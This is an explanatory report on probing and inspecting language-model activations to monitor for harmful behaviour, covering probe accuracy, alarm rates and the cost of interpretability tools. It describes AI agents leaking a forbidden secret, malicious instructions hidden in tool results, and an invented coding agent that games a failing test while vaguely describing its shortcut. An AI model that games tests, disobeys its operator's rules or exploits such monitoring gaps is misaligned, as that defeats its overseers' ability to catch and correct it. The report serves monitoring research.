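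Besides the individual numbers in an activation, a polynomial classifier weights products of them, first in pairs (z₁z₂, z₁z₃ and so on), then in threes, and so on up to a chosen degree. Written out in full, this takes far too many weights. An activation in Google's Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, which gives 28.9 million ordered pairs and 155 billion ordered triples. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build each term from a limited number R of learned directions. The score after n terms is

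s_n(z) = w₀ + w · z + Σ_{k=2…n} Σ_{r=1…R} λ_{k,r} (u_{k,r} · z)^k.

The first two parts are an ordinary linear probe. For each higher degree k, the classifier measures how far the activation z extends along each direction u_{k,r}, raises the result to the power k, and multiplies it by a learned weight λ_{k,r}. It then adds up all the terms. With R = 64 and terms up to degree five, the classifier for Gemma has 1,381,889 weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

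In the Othello example, suppose m (whose piece it is) and t (whose turn it is) take the values +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. A piece is then black exactly when the product mt is +1, so a single pairwise term can identify black pieces, which no linear probe could do. The formula can express this term with two directions, because mt = ¼(m + t)² − ¼(m − t)².

Stopping early works only if the shorter sums are themselves good classifiers. Ordinary training adjusts all the terms together to make only the full sum accurate, so the linear part might give a harmful prompt −3 as long as the quadratic part adds 5. Stopping after the linear part would then misclassify the prompt. Oldfield and colleagues instead train one degree at a time. They fit a linear probe, freeze its weights, and train the second-degree term to reduce the logistic regression loss of the sum so far. They then freeze that term and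 train the third. Each new term can only correct errors left by the earlier ones. When they trained all the terms together for comparison, the shorter sums were unreliable.

To classify a prompt, the program computes the linear score and converts it to a value p between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. If p is at most τ or at least 1 − τ, the program stops. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again. For example, with τ = 0.1, a prompt with a linear score of 0.6 has p = 0.65, so the program continues. The second term adds 1.1, which brings the total to 1.7 and p to 0.85. The third adds 0.8, which brings p to 0.92, and the program stops with two terms unused. A prompt with a linear score of −4 has p = 0.02 and exits at the first step. Because the rule uses p rather than rank, any amount of ordinary harmless traffic can exit at the first step. This makes the rule better suited to rare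 events than the median rule. However, a harmful prompt also exits at the first step if the linear probe gives it a p near 0.

The main test used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many written to fool safety filters. Oldfield and colleagues trained the classifiers on four-fifths of its 86,800 training examples, used the rest for validation, and tested the classifiers on 1,700 other examples. They report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table gives test F1 scores as percentages, averaged over five training runs, for the full classifier and three simpler alternatives.

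| Monitored model | Linear | Pairwise terms only | Neural network | Polynomial, five degrees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B (base) | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe on all four models, by between 0.04 and 1.35 points, and beat a neural network of about the same size each time. On Llama, the probe with only pairwise terms did better still. These differences are small compared with the drop from validation to test data. The linear probe on Gemma, for example, scored 97.8 on held-out training examples and 88.0 on the test set. The gains were larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, accuracy on requests for private information about individuals rose by almost 10%. But raising the polynomial's degree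 sometimes lowered the score.

With early exit, the classifier often matched its full version while using, on average, only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe. But this saves very little computation in absolute terms. Oldfield and colleagues average a prompt's activations before classifying it, so the full polynomial runs once per prompt and needs about 1.4 million multiplications, roughly one part in 20,000 of what Gemma computes for a single token. An operator could therefore run all five degrees on every prompt. Early exit would start to matter with thousands of such classifiers, or with one that ran on every token.

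A test on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, is closer to real monitoring because only about 7% of the prompts were toxic. The classifiers were trained on WildGuardMix, not ToxicChat. Compared with the linear probe, the polynomial classifier raised recall from 79 to 82% and cut the false positive rate from 12.5 to 8.0%. The researchers attribute many of the remaining false positives to labelling differences, since some prompts labelled harmless in ToxicChat would count as harmful in WildGuardMix.

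The higher terms still don't show what the activations represent. Oldfield and colleagues calculated how much each pair of neurons contributed to the score for a request for nuclear bomb instructions. The score after two degrees was 18.11, and the pairs they identify as strongest added 0.005 each. The explanation is mathematically exact, but it is spread over so many pairs that a person can't learn much from it. The researchers suggest that a language model could follow such a classifier as the last stage, and a tool that inspects activations in detail could also be used there.

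### Tokens, turns and sessions

An operator can escalate a few tokens, a turn (one message or one call to the model) or a whole session. In the illustrative 60-layer model, a turn of 1,000 tokens produces 0.96 GB of activations, a hundredth of what a long session produces. Inspecting a smaller unit takes fewer resources but leaves out context. The unit also determines whether the false positive rate is measured per token, per turn or per session.

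As with single tokens, every extra turn that a probe checks is another chance of a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the chance of at least one alarm in n independent checks as

1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the false alarm rate per check. With p at 5%, that is 23% for 5 checks, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a linear probe on conversations between pairs of AI agents. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share. The other asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The probe scored the first agent's activations at the last input token of each call, before the model produced any text. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control conversations where nobody asked for the secret. In new conversations with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the probe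 flagged 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret and 5.5% of calls in conversations where the agent never leaked it.

The harmless conversations had a median of 23 calls, and 59% of them contained at least one flag. If flags were independent, the figure would have been about 69%, but they tended to cluster in the same conversations. A reviewer who receives only the flagged calls sees about one harmless call in 18, but one who receives every conversation with a flag sees more than half of the harmless conversations, so the probe saves very little work. A threshold that flagged only about one harmless conversation in 20 caught 26% of the leaking ones by the time of the leak. Raghav chose that threshold on the test conversations to show the trade-off. When he set the threshold on the probe's training conversations instead, it flagged 29% of the harmless ones.

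Gao found a more extreme example on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. Gao then set a threshold meant to raise a false alarm in no more than 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which an attempt went wrong, so it was useless as a trigger despite its high AUROC. Ten attempts per case is a deliberately severe test, and a system that tries each task once would get fewer alarms.

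The choice of unit also affects how much test data an operator needs. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless units to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate below 5%. Fifty-nine turns from the same three sessions don't meet this requirement, because they aren't independent.

The operator can use different units for scoring and inspection. For example, a single token's score might trigger an inspection of the whole turn around it, and the inspector would examine the rest of the session only if that turn looked suspicious.

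### Whether the score says where to look

Token scores are an obvious guide to where an inspector should start, but how useful they are depends on the pooling rule. With mean pooling, the pooled score is the sum of each token's share. With max pooling, the whole score comes from one token. In a MultiMax probe, each head's maximum may come from a different token, which can give the inspector several places to start.

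An attention probe produces two numbers for each token, its own score and its weighted share of the total, and the two can be highest on different tokens. In the earlier prompt about a jammer, an inspector who followed the weights would have examined the reassuring words "research" and "purposes". Oldfield and colleagues' classifier produces no token scores because it takes powers of the averaged activation, which mix all the tokens together.

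Even a clear peak in the score shows only where the probe's direction is strongest. McKenzie and colleagues labelled whole conversations, so their probe wasn't trained to identify which token mattered. Attention also moves information forward through the text, so an activation late in a session can reflect something much earlier.

A probe's score can mislead about when to inspect, as in this invented example. A coding agent has to make a failing test pass. Around token 12,000, it stops looking for the bug and decides to return the answer the test expects, but it writes only that it will "handle this case directly". After much routine editing, it writes the line that returns the answer at token 31,000. A probe built from examples of finished code, like Goodfire's reward-hacking probe, might score 0.3 at the first point and 4.0 at the second, so a threshold of 2 would trigger inspection at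 the second point but not the first.

An inspector who examines 500 tokens around the peak will find the activations of a model writing a shortcut, which is already clear from the code. The activations that could show why the agent gave up on the honest fix are 19,000 tokens earlier, where the probe never fired. Inspecting everything from that decision to the peak involves about 18 GB of activations instead of 0.5 GB.

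Raghav's experiment doesn't contain a measured case of this kind, but the median score did jump sharply when the agent leaked the secret. In tests on scenarios the probe hadn't trained on, it picked out the leaking call from Qwen3-32B with an AUROC of 0.96. When Raghav retrained it to predict the leak one call ahead, the AUROC fell to 0.75. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the figures were 0.91 and 0.62, and most of what the probe detected one call ahead was that the agent had just read the file containing the secret. The data don't show whether the agents decided only at the last moment or decided earlier in a way that a linear probe at that position couldn't detect.

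The inspector also has to interpret the peak correctly. Right after the agent had read the secret, the probe's score crossed Raghav's threshold for 97 to 100% of disclosures, whether or not the operator's rule allowed them. The probe was mostly detecting that a disclosure was coming. Much of the signal also arrived with the latest message. On gpt-oss-20b, a probe limited to the newly arrived tokens reached an AUROC of 0.93. In such a case, an inspector should look at both how the model processed the other agent's request and what it did next.

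To reduce the risk of looking in the wrong place, an inspector can include a long stretch of text before the peak, check smaller earlier peaks, and examine the points where the agent changed its plan, even if their scores are low. All three require activations from well before the probe fired.

### Getting the activations back

By the time a probe's score crosses the threshold, the model is usually processing later tokens. To inspect the earlier activations, an operator can keep recent ones in a short buffer, write them all to storage, or recompute them by running the transcript through the model again.

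A buffer holds the most recent activations in memory and overwrites the oldest. Inspection can start almost immediately, using the model's original activations. For a server running 100 sessions of the illustrative model at once, storing the last 2,000 tokens of each session takes 192 GB for all 60 layers, or 3.2 GB for one layer. But the coding agent's decision came 19,000 tokens before the peak, so this buffer would have already overwritten those activations. A buffer of 20,000 tokens per session would need about 1.9 TB for all 60 layers.

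Storing everything from a long session takes 96 GB, as calculated earlier. Loading it is also slow, taking 19 seconds at an assumed reading speed of 5 GB a second.

Goodfire's account of recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking describes the steps in either option. For each activation it copies to the spare region of GPU memory, the software adds a record to a queue with the copy's location and the token it belongs to. Once the copy is complete, a second process moves it to main memory. A third compresses the data and writes it to disk.

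The labelling is complicated because the server keeps the GPUs busy by joining tokens from unrelated conversations into a single batch and cutting long prompts into chunks. Goodfire's software has to separate the conversations and put the chunks back in order. In a monitor, a mistake at this step would attach one user's activations to another user's session. The model was also split across eight GPUs, and Goodfire recorded the residual stream only after the GPUs' partial results had been combined.

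Goodfire's figure of 14,000 tokens a second is for recording activations while its model processed outputs that had been generated beforehand. A model can process existing text many tokens at a time, but it generates new text one token at a time, which is much slower per token. Servers also often prepare a fixed sequence of GPU operations for generating text, and Goodfire notes that this makes it difficult to add recording that switches on only under certain conditions. A recorder triggered by a probe would face this difficulty, so it is probably easier to record everything into a buffer and discard what the probe doesn't flag. Goodfire later adjusted Kimi's features while the model was reasoning, so access during generation is possible, but the account doesn't include a speed for it.

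At the same rate, replaying a session of 100,000 tokens would take about seven seconds, even for a model of Kimi's size. A single long session might take longer, because Goodfire measured the rate over many texts at once and recorded only one layer. Even so, replay may be no slower than loading all the layers from disk.

| | Short buffer | Storage | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for a 100,000-token session | 1.9 GB (last 2,000 tokens) | 96 GB | about 400 KB of text |
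| Delay before inspection | almost none | about 19 seconds at 5 GB a second | about 7 seconds at Goodfire's rate |
| Reaches back to | the last 2,000 tokens | the start | the start |
| Match with the original numbers | exact | exact, unless compression loses detail | close |

Replaying a session reproduces its activations only approximately, because computers round the results of their calculations, which makes the order of additions matter. For example, one common 16-bit format can't represent 2,049, so it rounds 2,048 + 1 down to 2,048, and adding another 1 still gives 2,048. Adding the two ones first gives 2,050. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and the small differences carry from layer to layer. They will rarely change which features an inspector finds, but a session that barely crossed the threshold the first time might not cross it again. In models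 like Kimi, which send each token through only a few of many specialised parts, a tiny difference can occasionally send a token to a different part and change its activation much more.

Raghav obtained all his activations by replaying saved prompts, and reports that the replays closely reproduced the original replies. This is some evidence that the activations also matched, though two runs can produce the same words from slightly different activations. Goodfire doesn't report how closely its recorded activations match those from the original generation.

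Missing text is a bigger danger than rounding. The replay needs the system prompt, every tool result and any hidden reasoning, in the original format. Raghav's gpt-oss-20b agent kept its hidden reasoning in the input only until the end of the turn, so the model received a different version of the conversation on each call. An operator who replayed the final transcript in one pass would compute activations that the model never had. The safe approach is to save the exact input and output of every call.

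Most operators could reasonably combine the methods, keeping a small buffer for the layers they expect to need immediately and using replay for everything else.

### Holding back the answer or inspecting it later

Holding back the answer until the inspection finishes can prevent harm, but it delays the response. An inspection that runs afterwards can take hours and include several replays of the session and a human review, but by then the user has the answer or the agent has acted. The operator can still close an account, undo some changes or fix the weakness before the next attempt.

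In the example of 100,000 sessions, suppose each flagged session waits 7 seconds for a replay and 30 seconds for the inspection. The average delay across all sessions is only 0.4 seconds, but 1,089 sessions wait the full 37 seconds, and 999 of those are harmless. Delays are more common for agents if the probe checks every call. At the rate in Raghav's experiment, 59% of the harmless conversations would stop at least once.

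Raghav suggests two thresholds. A lenient one sends individual calls for review before they take effect, and a strict one, set per conversation, halts the agent. He also recommends giving the reviewer different information from the probe, because a second check of the same input didn't help. At the strict setting, halting only when the probe and a text monitor agreed caught at most 9 of 38 leaking conversations, compared with 10 for the probe alone. Requiring two strict detectors to agree can only remove detections at a given threshold, so this test is weaker evidence about a lenient probe followed by a careful inspection.

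Raghav's probe gave a strong signal just before the leak but only a weak one a call earlier, so a blocking inspection could have stopped the leak only by holding the call that contained it. An operator can compromise by letting the agent continue reversible work and holding only irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. These have to include ordinary messages, because in the conversations Raghav used for development, 44% of Qwen3-32B's leaks were in the plain reply at the end of a turn, which a check on tool calls would have missed.

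## The tools of detailed inspection and what each costs

Whether an inspection can finish before an answer goes out depends mostly on the tool. The extra computation ranges from a few percent of what the monitored model has already done to tens of thousands of times that amount. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for a 1,000-token turn on the illustrative model, which has 60 layers and a width of 8,000. The model does one forward pass per token, so the turn takes 1,000 forward passes of about 9.2 × 10¹⁰ operations each. If the operator hasn't kept the activations, replaying the turn takes another 1,000 passes.

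### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes one activation and produces a short list of features, each with a strength. Its encoder computes the strengths,

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation,

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here x is the activation, and z has one number for each feature in the dictionary. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of directions weighted by their strengths, plus a constant. The encoder and decoder train together to minimise

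L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_i|.

The squared distance penalises a poor copy, the sum penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the balance between the two. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that the penalty on strength makes a stronger feature worthwhile only if it improves the copy enough to offset that penalty.

Suppose the activation is [1.6, 1.2] and the dictionary has three features, with directions [1, 0], [0, 1] and [0.8, 0.6]. The autoencoder could rebuild the activation from the first two features with strengths of 1.6 and 1.2, or from the third alone with a strength of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, but the first has a total strength of 2.8 and the second has a total of 2, so training favours the single feature.

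The encoder has to find this solution in one step. Measuring how far the activation extends along each direction gives 1.6, 1.2 and 2.0. A bias of −1.8 removes the two unwanted features but also shrinks the third to 0.2. Many newer autoencoders avoid this by using JumpReLU, which sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 1.8, the values become 0, 0 and 2.0. Another option, TopK, keeps only the k largest values.

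An autoencoder that reconstructs an activation accurately may still have identified the wrong features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that a single pass through an encoder only approximates the best sparse solution, and that the errors are largest when features are correlated or form hierarchies, as is common in real models.

With 128,000 features, encoding one activation takes 8,000 × 128,000 ≈ 1 billion multiplications and as many additions, or about 2% of a forward pass. Encoding all 60 layers takes about 130% of a forward pass. The 60 encoders would also need about 123 GB of memory at 2 bytes per weight, compared with about 92 GB for the model. Decoding adds very little computation because only the active features contribute, and an inspector who only wants the list of active features can skip it.

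The operator also has to train the autoencoder beforehand. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to run the network and four to work out how to adjust it. An autoencoder for one layer has about 2 billion weights, so training it on 8 billion tokens, the amount in Lieberum and colleagues' storage example, takes about 10²⁰ operations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates for a similar kind of training that imply about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour on an H100, a GPU common in data centres. At that rate, one layer takes about 54 H100-hours. Running the model over the text takes about 410 more, but a single run can collect the activations from every layer. The total is about 460 H100-hours for one layer and 3,700 for all 60.

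Developers can train inspection tools at a much larger scale. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes an OpenAI dictionary of about 512,000 features for GPT-4o, trained on 136 billion tokens of general text and then on 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. For *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

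Each feature also needs a description, because the autoencoder identifies it only by a number. The usual method is to show a language model the texts that activate the feature most strongly and ask what they have in common. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) did this with GPT-5 mini, using five texts per feature. The whole procedure, including sorting the features into groups, cost about a tenth of a cent per feature. At that price, describing the 128,000 features of one layer costs about $130, and describing those of all 60 layers costs about $7,700. An operator could also wait and describe only the features that appear in flagged sessions.

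### Running a one-layer dictionary all the time

A one-layer dictionary takes 2% of the model's computation, so an operator might not need a probe to decide when to run it. An operator with 1,000 GPUs serving the model would need roughly 20 more to encode every token at that layer. This is over 100,000 times as much computation as a linear probe takes, but it is still practical. Because the encoder runs while the activations are still in memory, the operator also doesn't have to buffer, store or replay anything to get the features.

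An operator who already knows which features matter needs far less computation. Tillman and Mossing switched from TopK to JumpReLU after training because TopK has to compute every feature's strength to find the largest, while JumpReLU treats each feature separately. They took each feature's maximum strength over all tokens, kept the features whose maxima differed most, on average, between true and harmless examples, and trained a linear classifier on those. About 1,000 features worked best. Computing only those takes 16 million operations per token, or 1/5,800 of a forward pass.

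Tillman and Mossing recommend a classifier trained on autoencoder features over one trained on raw activations when computation is limited. They tested this on detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers, and on classifying film reviews. The harassment test set had only 149 true cases. They also acknowledge that earlier comparisons gave mixed results, which fits McKenzie and colleagues' decision to avoid autoencoders. When more computation is available, they recommend adding a question about the monitored category to the transcript and running a probe on the resulting activations, which requires another pass through the model.

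Reading the features still needs a trigger. If 64 features are active on each token, as in OpenAI's dictionary, the 1,000-token turn produces 64,000 entries, and a session of 100,000 tokens produces 6.4 million. That is too much for a person to read, and having a language model read it would take far more than 2% of the original computation. A dictionary that runs all the time is therefore most useful as a richer probe, with its feature lists available when somebody decides to inspect them. It also covers only one layer, so it can't show how the model got from one feature to the next.

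### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the steps behind a single output token on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic build these graphs from transcoders. A sparse autoencoder copies its input, but a transcoder, as Lieberum and colleagues explain, predicts the output of a layer's feed-forward part from that part's input. The transcoder's features therefore describe a step of the computation.

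In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the cross-layer transcoder, features at one layer can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a₁ + D_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the layer's feed-forward part. E and D are the encoder and decoder weights.

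Replacing the real feed-forward outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model that only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was very confident. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the difference between the predicted and actual outputs as error terms for each prompt they study, and hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly, but may compute it through different steps.

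Holding these parts fixed makes the influence of one feature on another a simple product. If source feature s has strength a_s and target feature t responds to it with weight w, the edge between them is

A = a_s × w.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature with strength 2 and weight 1.5 would add 3 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. If a "capital" feature adds 1 and an unrelated feature subtracts 0.5, the total is 3.5. The "say Austin" feature becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold.

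Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the features that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one feature in ten and one edge in 500. The result still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of edges, so a researcher groups features with similar roles and draws a simpler diagram of the groups.

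For the sum 36 + 59, the finished diagram for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path working out the last digit while others estimated the size of the answer. The paths then combined to give 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit changed to 8, which is the last digit of 9 + 9.

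Reading the graphs takes the most human time. In 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding a circuit took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Patel and colleagues put full annotation of a graph at one to two researcher-hours. At 1.5 hours per graph and only one graph per session, the 1,089 flagged sessions in the earlier example would take one person about 1,600 hours, or 41 working weeks.

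Building the graph also takes a lot of computation. The program finds what influenced each active feature by running a backward pass, which goes through the model in reverse. With about 100 active features per token, a 1,000-token turn has about 100,000 of them. If each backward pass takes as much computation as running the turn forward, the full graph takes up to 100,000 times the turn's original computation. This estimate is on the high side because the program skips the frozen parts. The program can instead start from the output and follow only the most influential features. Limiting it to 1,000 features reduces the factor to 1,000.

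This effort explains one output token, so someone still has to choose the token. A graph also shows what information attention moved, but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add explanations of the attention patterns.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two of Google's open models. A transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 H100-hours, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,844. By the same arithmetic, a transcoder for the illustrative model would take about 19,000 H100-hours, with 128,000 features per layer and 3 billion tokens of text. Nearly all of a transcoder's weights are in the decoders, because each feature needs a separate set of decoder weights for every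 later layer it writes to.

Training a separate transcoder for each layer takes much less computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports about 140 hours on H200 GPUs to train five sets covering every layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, or 28 hours per set. Tracing a single circuit in one of the paper's case studies took about three H200-hours, so a graph can take substantial GPU time as well as the researcher's time. Ameisen and colleagues found that their cross-layer version needed many fewer features and did at least as well with the same amount of training computation. Operators of popular open models can avoid some of the work by using the library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

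### What automation has changed

In early 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried several automated ways of grouping features, but none covered the range of groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later grouped features using fixed rules based on how each feature responds to a set of related prompts, so a researcher can trace and correct every assignment.

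*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automates more of the process and also does without transcoders. The program measures how much each of the model's own feed-forward neurons influences the output and discards those whose influence is below a threshold. For each remaining neuron, it calculates which input tokens activated it and which output tokens it promoted, then groups neurons with similar results. One language model describes each group, and another uses the description to predict the group's measured effects, with more accurate predictions giving the description a higher score.

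On questions about state capitals, the automated descriptions of what activated each group had an average correlation of 0.77 with the measurements, compared with 0.78 for human descriptions. Automated descriptions of the groups' effects on the output did better than human ones, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. A person still chose the number of groups. Because the method uses neurons, there is no dictionary to train, so an operator can try it on a new model immediately.

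In Patel and colleagues' simpler method, a language model reads the descriptions of the features in a pruned graph and sorts the features into named groups. This cost about $0.05 per graph for graphs of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for graphs of about 585. At the higher price, labelling one graph for each of the 1,089 flagged sessions would cost about $650.

Patel and colleagues compared these groups with human ones by giving a language model the description of a group and ten features, one of which belonged to it. The model picked the right feature 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automated groups of similar size. Because a language model made the choices, this test may favour groups that seem coherent to language models. For questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 cases. But on arithmetic, its labels were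 too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found, partly because the method ignores where features are in the prompt and how they influence each other.

Patel and colleagues also generated and labelled graphs for 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia. A stronger language model rated how interesting each graph was, and people reviewed only the top ten. They found two worth presenting, including one in which features for rivers were active before the text had mentioned water. Labelling cost $0.05 per graph, or roughly $50 in total. Each graph took little computation because the passages were one or two sentences long and the inspected model had 2 billion parameters. For long sessions from a large model, computing the graphs would probably become the main expense.

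### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects a model's answer. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and the same question about Chicago. The inspector runs the Dallas prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Chicago prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and token with the saved one. If the answer moves from Springfield toward Austin, the model uses information in that activation to choose its answer.

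To measure this, let m be the model's score for Austin minus its score for Springfield. The normalised effect of the swap is

effect = (m_patched − m_Chicago) / (m_Dallas − m_Chicago).

If m is 4 on the Dallas prompt, −4 on the Chicago prompt and 2 after the swap, the effect is 6/8 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it reproduced the Dallas result.

Each swap requires another run. For a 20-token prompt, trying every layer and position takes 60 × 20 = 1,200 runs, or 24,000 forward passes. For the 1,000-token turn, it takes 60,000 runs and 60 million forward passes, enough to process 600 sessions of 100,000 tokens. Reusing everything the model computes before the swap saves about three-quarters of the work on average, which leaves about 15 million.

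Starting with larger pieces saves more runs. The inspector could first swap blocks spanning 100 tokens and 10 layers, which takes 60 runs for the whole turn, and then test each of the 1,000 activations in the most important block. This takes 1,060 runs in total instead of 60,000, but it can miss an effect that is spread over several blocks.

A faster approximation, attribution patching, uses gradients. A gradient g shows how much m would change if each number in an activation changed slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for every layer and token, and the estimated effect of a swap on m is

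change in m ≈ (x_Dallas − x_Chicago) · g.

Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate all 60,000 effects, using about three times the turn's original computation. The estimate assumes that a full swap has proportionally the same effect as a tiny change. That assumption fails when the model's response levels off or switches suddenly, so an inspector would want to confirm the largest effects with real swaps. Checking 20 of them takes at most 20 more runs.

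Patching needs no training in advance, but the need for a matching prompt is a serious obstacle for a monitor. Someone has to write a benign version of the flagged session, keep the tokens aligned, and decide which difference in the output to measure. In a long agent session, changing one early message could change every later action and tool result. Patching therefore works best when the inspector already has a specific suspicion about a short passage.

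### Natural language autoencoders

An activation verbalizer describes an activation in words, so the inspector needs neither labelled features nor a second prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together, both initialized as copies of the monitored model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone.

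Training minimises the average squared error,

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where h is the activation scaled to length 1, V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives 0 and a perfect copy gives 1. Their finished systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

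An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as input in place of a token. The researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and write what a language model would probably be representing at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This training gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

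In the next stage, the verbalizer describes new activations, and the reconstructor's error determines each description's reward. Reinforcement learning makes higher-reward descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier style. Without the initial summaries, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

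A verbalizer could develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Writing the descriptions takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer is as large as the monitored model and needs a forward pass for every token it writes. A 100-word description has about 130 tokens, so it takes about 130 forward passes to explain an activation that the monitored model produced in less than one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions run to about 500 tokens. At that length, describing every token of the 1,000-token turn at one layer takes 500,000 forward passes, and a 100,000-token session takes 50 million. The researchers consider it impractical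 to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

An inspector can describe a selection of tokens instead. Fifty descriptions take 25,000 forward passes, and the server can generate them in parallel. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, they would be ready in about ten seconds, soon enough to hold back an answer. But the selection can miss important tokens. In one evaluation, the researchers described 50 random tokens from each response, and the descriptions showed the model suspecting a test less often than its text openly said so. A probe's token scores could guide the selection, subject to the problems with peaks described earlier.

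Descriptions can also contain false details. The researchers found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Checking for recurrence over ten tokens takes ten times as many forward passes, or about 5,000 for one point in the text. The verbalizer might also infer something that the activation doesn't contain. The researchers suggest using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing them with other methods, which may take more compute.

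For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours, on top of the initial training. This covers only one layer, and the choice of layer affects what appears in the descriptions, so an operator may need more than one system.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers a question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt that contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the activations to its residual stream at the placeholders:

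h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where v is the activation under inspection and h is the oracle's own activation at that placeholder. The formula scales v to the length of h. An activation of length 250 added to one of length 10 is thus first shrunk to 10, so the oracle can accept activations of very different sizes.

The oracle trains on about a million examples with known answers. These include questions about the instructions the monitored model received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. Training adjusts a small set of added weights. It took 10 H100-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 H200-hours for one with 70 billion, much less than a natural language autoencoder needs.

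An oracle is also much faster to use, because one question can cover many activations. Asking about the whole 1,000-token turn at one layer takes about 1,050 forward passes: about one per placeholder, plus perhaps 50 for a short question and answer. That is slightly more than it took to process the turn originally. However, an oracle may not use that many activations well, because the word-prediction examples in its training had at most 20.

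The inspector has to know what to ask, and the question itself can bias the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles confidently made up explanations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination, vagueness and the difficulty of verifying answers as current weaknesses. It proposes improving the training conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions.

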